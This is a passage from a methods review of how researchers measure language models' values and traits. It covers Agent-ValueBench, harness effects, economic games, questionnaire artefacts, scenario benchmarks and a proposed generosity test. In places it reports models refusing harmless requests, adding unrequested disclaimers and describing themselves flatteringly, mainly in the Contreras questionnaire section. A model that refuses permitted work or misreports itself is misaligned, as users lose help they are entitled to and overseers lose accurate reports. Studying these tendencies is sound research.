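*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied values in agents' conduct on a much larger scale, with 394 simulated environments and 4,335 tasks covering 28 systems of values and traits. Each task sets two values against each other without naming them. For each task, the researchers prepared two example runs, one favouring each value, and used them to write scoring rules. A language model then scored, from 0 to 10, how strongly each agent's run expressed each value.

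The 14 models tested had similar profiles. On tasks based on moral foundations theory, the average score was 8.0 for loyalty and 5.3 for authority. On tasks based on the HEXACO personality dimensions, honesty-humility was among the two lowest priorities for 13 of the 14 models. These low rankings don't necessarily contradict the flattering way models describe themselves.

But the scores depend heavily on the tasks. The benchmark includes two versions of moral foundations theory, from 2008 and 2023, each with its own tasks. The scores above come from the 2008 version. In the 2023 version, the published scores of the same 14 models average about 4.6 for loyalty and 7.3 for authority, the reverse of the order above. Gemini 3 Flash scored 2.1 for authority on one set of tasks and 7.2 on the other. Such large differences would be surprising if both sets measured how much an agent respects authority.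 The shared profile may therefore reflect the situations in the tasks more than the agents.

Dong and colleagues also changed the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 in several harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code. In 74% of cases, a model's score on a value varied by more than one point between harnesses. Kimi K2.5, for example, scored 3.5 for purity in Claude Code and 7.0 in OpenClaw. If the deployed system is the respondent, it includes the harness, so a score from one product may not apply to another that uses the same model.

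Dong and colleagues conclude that changing the harness matters about as much as changing the model family. The evidence for this is weak, because they compare the harness's effect on single values with differences between models' averages over many values, and averages vary less. Models also differed a lot on single values, with authority scores ranging from 2.1 for Gemini 3 Flash to 7.8 for Grok 4.20.

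The researchers turned the same items into multiple-choice questions to compare stated values with those shown in tasks, covering four models and two value systems. They report "strikingly divergent value tendencies" between the two formats. This suggests that a model's choice in a described situation poorly predicts what it does when it has to act. But these weren't standard questionnaires, so the comparison doesn't show whether scores on an established values inventory would match an agent's behavior. Four models would also be too few to test whether such scores rank agents correctly.

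### From economic games to agent tasks

Even in people, the evidence that economic games predict everyday behavior is mixed. Fish and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Dean Karlan in which trustworthiness in a trust game predicted whether people repaid loans, and a 2019 study by Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez in which games about social preferences did not predict small everyday good deeds.

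For language models, the closest thing to a positive result is the study in which 41 open models' play in economic games predicted how well teams of them carried out scientific tasks. This is indirect evidence about concern for others, because a team's results depend on ability as well as cooperation. Fish and colleagues also mention work by Binz and others (2026), in which models' preferences between efficiency and equality predicted their political slant, but that work concerns opinions rather than agent tasks.

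Abels and colleagues found that preference tests didn't consistently predict how models played games about shared resources and risks. One reason may be that the tests mostly measure one concern at a time, while in the games several concerns conflict, such as the player's own payoff, inequality and the environment. A model may protect the environment when nothing else is at stake, but put its own payoff first when it has to choose between the two.

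Persona prompts assigned the priorities in that study, so its results are mainly about induced preferences. The same is true of the Port of Mars games, where Slumbers and colleagues found that players assigned a selfish orientation were far more likely than prosocial players to ask for more resources than they offered in a trade. This doesn't show that a model's default score would predict how it bargains.

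By default, models can also fail to adjust their play to the situation. *Collective-risk* games ask players to contribute to a common fund, and everyone may lose money if the group contributes too little. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports that agents often contributed even when there was no risk of a loss. Telling them that only their own payoff mattered reduced most of these contributions. Yet only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little when the risk was low and its fair share when the risk was high. A fixed habit of contributing might carry over quite well to other tasks because it doesn't depend on the circumstances. But calling it concern for others would be misleading if the agent contributes just as much when nobody benefits.

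Agents differ in how they bargain and bid. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested two models in auctions where the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. One model did this in all 30 trials and the other in only one. The second model usually bid close to the true value, so the difference in behaviour was smaller than it looks from these counts. Two models are too few to show whether a dictator game would have predicted this difference.

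No published study seems to have tested whether models' dictator, ultimatum or social value orientation scores, measured without assigned personas, predict how the same models negotiate, share resources or delegate work as agents using tools. The same gap exists for safety-relevant behaviour. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Slama and others related to tasks such as refusing requests, but it covers only five unnamed models, so a correlation would have to be at least about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

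AgentHabit's tasks would be a reasonable place to start, because some of the habits they measure affect the user's interests, such as whether an agent admits that it has changed the user's requirements. Researchers could give the same 18 models the slider measure in several wordings and option orders, then compare each model's angle with its habits. But with only 18 models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.47 to be significant, which is roughly twice the correlation between the slider measure and cooperation in people.

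## Instruments designed for language models

Researchers can fix many of the faults in human tests, but each fix addresses a different fault. For example, a questionnaire that corrects for a model's tendency to agree with statements can still be skewed by its tendency to choose answers that make it look good.

| Change to the test | Explanation it helps exclude | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
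| Equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items | The model leans towards one end of the scale | The model gives flattering answers |
| Every option in every position | The model prefers a position | The model guesses what the user wants |
| Newly written parallel items | The model recalls published items | The model recognises what the new items measure |
| Items from real requests | The items have little to do with how people use models | The model describes itself inaccurately |

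Balanced keying is the easiest of these changes, and *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* used it to estimate bias separately from the trait. But balancing cancels a bias without adding information about the trait. A model that always picks the first option gets a middling score on a balanced test, so researchers should also report how often the model chose the same answer after they swapped the order of the options.

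Rewording test items can change what a study seems to show about training. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On the original values questionnaire, the share of variation explained by the value an item measures rose from 42% to 61% after tuning. On items rewritten to disguise the values, the share stayed at about 45%. Tuning seems to have made answers more coherent mainly on items whose subject was easy to recognize. But the study compared only four pairs of models, and there is about a 1 in 16 probability that the effect would be smaller on the disguised items in all four by chance.

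### Items from real questions

The replies to users in that study came from *Value Portrait*, a benchmark by Han, Choi and colleagues (2025). GPT-4o wrote all 520 in answer to real questions. At first the researchers told it which value each reply should express, but only about 11% of the replies matched the intended value. They then asked for varied replies instead and used people's ratings to find out what each one measured.

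About 46 people rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking. A reply became an item for a value such as benevolence if these ratings correlated at 0.3 or more with the raters' scores for that value. This is a stricter test than asking annotators which value a text expresses. When Han and colleagues checked samples from two older datasets in the same way, only 5% and 10% of the items matched their labels.

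However, some items will have passed by chance. The 520 replies and 15 values and traits give 7,800 correlations. With 46 raters, a correlation stronger than 0.3 in either direction occurs by chance about 4% of the time, so around 335 would pass even if no reply measured anything. 836 passed, and as many as 40% of those could be false. Woojung Song and colleagues later tested the labels on people whose answers hadn't been used to choose them. The labelled value explained 8.4% of the variation in average ratings, compared with 2.3% by chance, so the items do measure something in people, but not much.

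Han and colleagues then had 44 models rate how similar the replies were to their "own thoughts", using six prompts, three of which reversed the options. Alphas ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, but the items kept for each value are all forward-keyed, so response bias could inflate these figures. The researchers subtracted each model's average rating from its value scores. This removes a general tendency to rate high or low from the profile, but not from an alpha calculated on the original ratings.

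The models were also still describing themselves. When Song and colleagues used the probability of producing each reply instead of a rating, the labelled value explained about 4% of the variation, no more than expected by chance. Models could rarely tell which value a reply was meant to measure (an average F1 of 0.09, against 0.69 to 0.83 for the published questionnaires), which makes it hard for them to tailor their answers to the test. But if many of the labels are false, the replies often don't express the value the models were asked to identify.

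### Eight thousand scenarios

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* introduced TRAIT, whose items are much easier to recognise. GPT-4 expanded 71 questionnaire items about the Big Five and three dark traits into 1,600 descriptions of behaviour, then placed each in five everyday situations. Each of the 8,000 questions has four answers, two typical of someone high in the trait and two of someone low in it. Two psychologists' judgements of a sample of 200 items matched the intended level 97.5% of the time.

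| Average over eight models | Big Five Inventory | TRAIT, Big Five items |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to answer in free text | 53.9% | 3.1% |
| Answer changed with option order | 62.0% | 33.5% |
| Answer changed with the instructions | 37.2% | 31.6% |
| Answer changed with paraphrasing | 22.9% | 24.5% |

Scenarios almost eliminated refusals and nearly halved the effect of option order, but they didn't make answers more robust to paraphrasing.

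The psychologists' agreement shows that the answers appear to match the traits, but not that extraverts would choose the extraverted ones. In one question, a user who walks to clear their mind says that inviting friends makes the walks sociable instead of peaceful, and asks what to do. Recommending solo walks counts as low extraversion, though it may just be good advice.

Answers also varied a lot between situations. For 51.9% of the descriptions of agreeableness, models gave high answers in two or three of the five situations. If each answer were decided by a coin toss, such a split would occur 62.5% of the time. A single scenario is therefore weak evidence about a model, although an average over a thousand scenarios could distinguish two models reliably.

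### Asking about things models do

Both benchmarks use human values or traits. Sühr and colleagues recommend looking for dimensions on which models themselves differ. Contreras (2026) built a questionnaire that takes this approach in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. It has 300 new items about behaviour such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered each item 30 times in separate conversations. Their answers to the 240 items that were direct statements formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. All five had alphas of at least 0.93, and they reappeared when Contreras analysed the other half of the runs.

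The models also replied to 20 everyday prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies on the same five properties. Self-reports correlated with these ratings at only 0.09 on average, with a 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.18. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words the models wrote.

Contreras considers guardedness the most informative failure because human raters were most consistent about it, but the correlation was still −0.14. The ratings may be part of the problem. Models that people rated as more guarded used fewer refusal phrases (−0.42), while models that described themselves as guarded tended to use more (0.39, with an interval that just includes zero). Contreras set the phrase count aside because it disagreed with the raters. The count might be a poor measure of refusal, but the raters might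 also have been judging something else, such as a cautious tone.

The result also depends on whether people or language models do the rating. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models and 0.18 with ratings by people. A researcher who used only model judges would have thought the scale worked fairly well.

### What remains after removing a model's general lean

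Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, avoided self-description altogether. They had ten open models, with 14 to 235 billion weights, rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, concrete or masculine each word is. Each model rated every word five times on each scale, which produced about 75 million ratings. For each scale, the researchers split the rating of word $i$ by model $j$ on repetition $k$ into

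$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average rating, $\tau_i$ is how far the average rating of word $i$ across all the models is above or below $\mu$, and $\beta_j$ is model $j$'s general tendency to give high or low ratings. The term $\iota_{ij}$ is model $j$'s particular reaction to word $i$, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is noise.

Suppose the average rating is 4, models typically rate "storm" 2 points higher, and one model rates everything half a point higher than the others. We would expect that model to give "storm" 6.5. If its five ratings average 7.5, its particular reaction to "storm" is about +1. The repetitions are essential because a single rating of 7.5 could be noise.

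On average, these particular reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variance, ranging from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender. The models' shared view of the words accounted for 32.1%. General leans and noise accounted for the rest. In simulated data without such reactions, the same analysis attributed less than 0.033% of the variance to them, so sampling noise can't explain the result.

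Kriegmair and Wulff conclude that response bias can't explain the 16.9% either, but their equation removes only a model's tendency to rate every word higher or lower by the same amount. A model that uses the ends of the scale more than others will rate exciting words too high and calm words too low, and both errors end up in $\iota_{ij}$. If each model's spread of ratings is divided by the average spread, and the results have a standard deviation of $s$, these errors add $s^2$ times the variance of $\tau_i$ to the variance of $\iota_{ij}$. To produce the full 16.9%, $s$ would have to be about $\sqrt{16.9/32.1} \approx 0.73$, which is implausibly large. Differences in how models use the scale could therefore explain part of the figure, but probably not most of it.

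Another analysis supports this. On average, a model's own reactions on the other 13 scales explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much of the variance in its particular reactions on one scale as another model's reactions did. We would expect no such advantage if models differed only in how much of each scale they used. But the ratio doesn't show how accurate the predictions were, since explaining 2% of the variance instead of 1% would also give a ratio of 2.

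The study is good evidence that models differ in stable, detailed ways, at least with one fixed prompt per scale, but it is not evidence of broad dispositions such as generosity. A model that was more generous than others in every situation would have a high $\beta_j$, which this analysis treats as bias. To interpret generally high ratings as a disposition, researchers need reverse-keyed items or another way to distinguish them from a habit of choosing high numbers. Kriegmair and Wulff also leave open whether these reactions predict behaviour. A model might rate "nurse" as unusually feminine and still write identical references for male and female nurses.

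### Is full validation practical?

Lin sets out a complete procedure in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*. Researchers state their claim, validate the instrument, design the experiment, run and document it, analyse the results, and limit their conclusions to what they tested. The evidence they need depends on the claim. Showing that a model labels texts accurately may be enough to justify using it for that task, but describing a model's dispositions requires a reliable instrument and the full range of validity evidence.

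Some of this is easy to do. Lin suggests repeating a test until the 95% interval for the average score is within ±0.2 points on a five-point scale. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, this takes about 24 runs. Lin's naming rule requires no extra runs. Under this rule, the result is called "response-organisation tendency" unless there is evidence to justify the name "conscientiousness".

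Finding enough independently developed models is harder. Lin recommends at least 20 models for stable estimates of how they vary. Sühr and colleagues mention a leaderboard with about 4,500, but many of those are modified versions of a very few pre-trained models.

Measurement invariance is the least practical requirement. Lin says researchers may need to establish it before comparing models, but the usual methods require many respondents in each group, and each model is only one respondent. A more realistic check is whether two models differ in the same direction and by a similar amount across items.

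Validation may also need to be repeated, since evidence about one version of a model may not apply to the next. A laboratory could rerun an automated test on each release but could hardly repeat expert reviews and large human studies every few months.

Lin's example shows how easily researchers can use a self-report when direct observation would be simpler. One item asks what the model would do first if a user wrote "Tell me about quantum entanglement", which could refer to physics or a film. A researcher could just send that message and see what the model does.

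### Testing whether one model is more generous than another

A researcher who wants to establish that model A is more generous than model B must first define generosity. A workable definition is how often the deployed system accepts a lower payoff for itself to give someone else a higher one, when nobody has told it whether to share. The payoff should be something the system is working towards, such as computing time it needs for its assigned task.

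Control questions can show whether a model gives up something it values when it shares. The researcher offers each model a choice between 60 and 40 units for itself, with the other party getting 50 either way. If A takes the 60 less often than B, A may share more because it cares less about its own payoff, and the claim fails. The researcher should also include choices where the other party is already ahead and others where sharing reduces the total. If A no longer shares more than B when the other party is ahead, A may prefer equality. If the difference disappears when sharing reduces the total, A may prefer larger totals.

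The researcher then writes roughly twenty stories with the same payoffs, involving computing time, laboratory equipment or seats on a bus, and avoids the wording of published games. People who don't know the hypothesis should check that what each party deserves doesn't vary between stories. The claim fails if A leads in only a few of the stories, because the difference is then specific to those stories.

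Every choice appears in both orders. Suppose model A always picked the first option and model B always picked the second. If the generous option always came first, A would look perfectly generous and B perfectly selfish. With both orders, each would score 50%. If A scores as more generous than B only when the generous option is in one position, the result reflects a difference in position bias.

Each choice also needs several runs in new conversations, with the system prompt and settings that users would get. Testing two models on twenty stories, with three kinds of choice, two orders and ten runs, requires 2,400 answers, which is affordable. If the difference between the models disappears in a second batch, it was probably due to chance, or the developer changed one of the models between batches.

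The analysis should treat each story, not each run, as one observation. Suppose A makes the generous choice 62% of the time and B makes it 50% of the time, and the gap varies between stories with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With ten stories, the 95% interval for the average gap is about −2 to 26 points, so the claim isn't established. With twenty stories, the interval is about 3 to 21 points.

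Even a clear gap can be small compared with the variation within each model. If switching between two ordinary system prompts changes A's score by 25 points, a gap of 12 doesn't support a general claim about A. The researcher can claim only that one product is more generous than another. To learn whether 12 points is a large difference between models, they would need to test about twenty models and compare the variance between them with the variance across stories, prompts and runs.

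Finally, the researcher predicts what the models will do in agent tasks not used to develop the test. Agents might share a computing quota, divide work or decide whether to help another agent when doing so would set back their own task. The researcher records the predictions in advance and measures sharing from logs of the agents' actions. If A shares more in at least 10 of 12 tasks, luck is an unlikely explanation, since 12 coin tosses give at least 10 heads only about 2% of the time. If A shares more in about half of them, the claim holds for the stories but not for how the models act as agents.

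Success with two models still wouldn't validate the test, because A might share more for another reason, such as understanding the tasks better. With twenty models, the correlation between the generosity score and sharing would have to be about 0.44 or higher to be statistically significant. The score should also predict sharing better than the model's size or developer does, and better than assuming that every model behaves like a typical assistant. Otherwise, the researcher has no evidence that the score adds anything to what was already known about the models.
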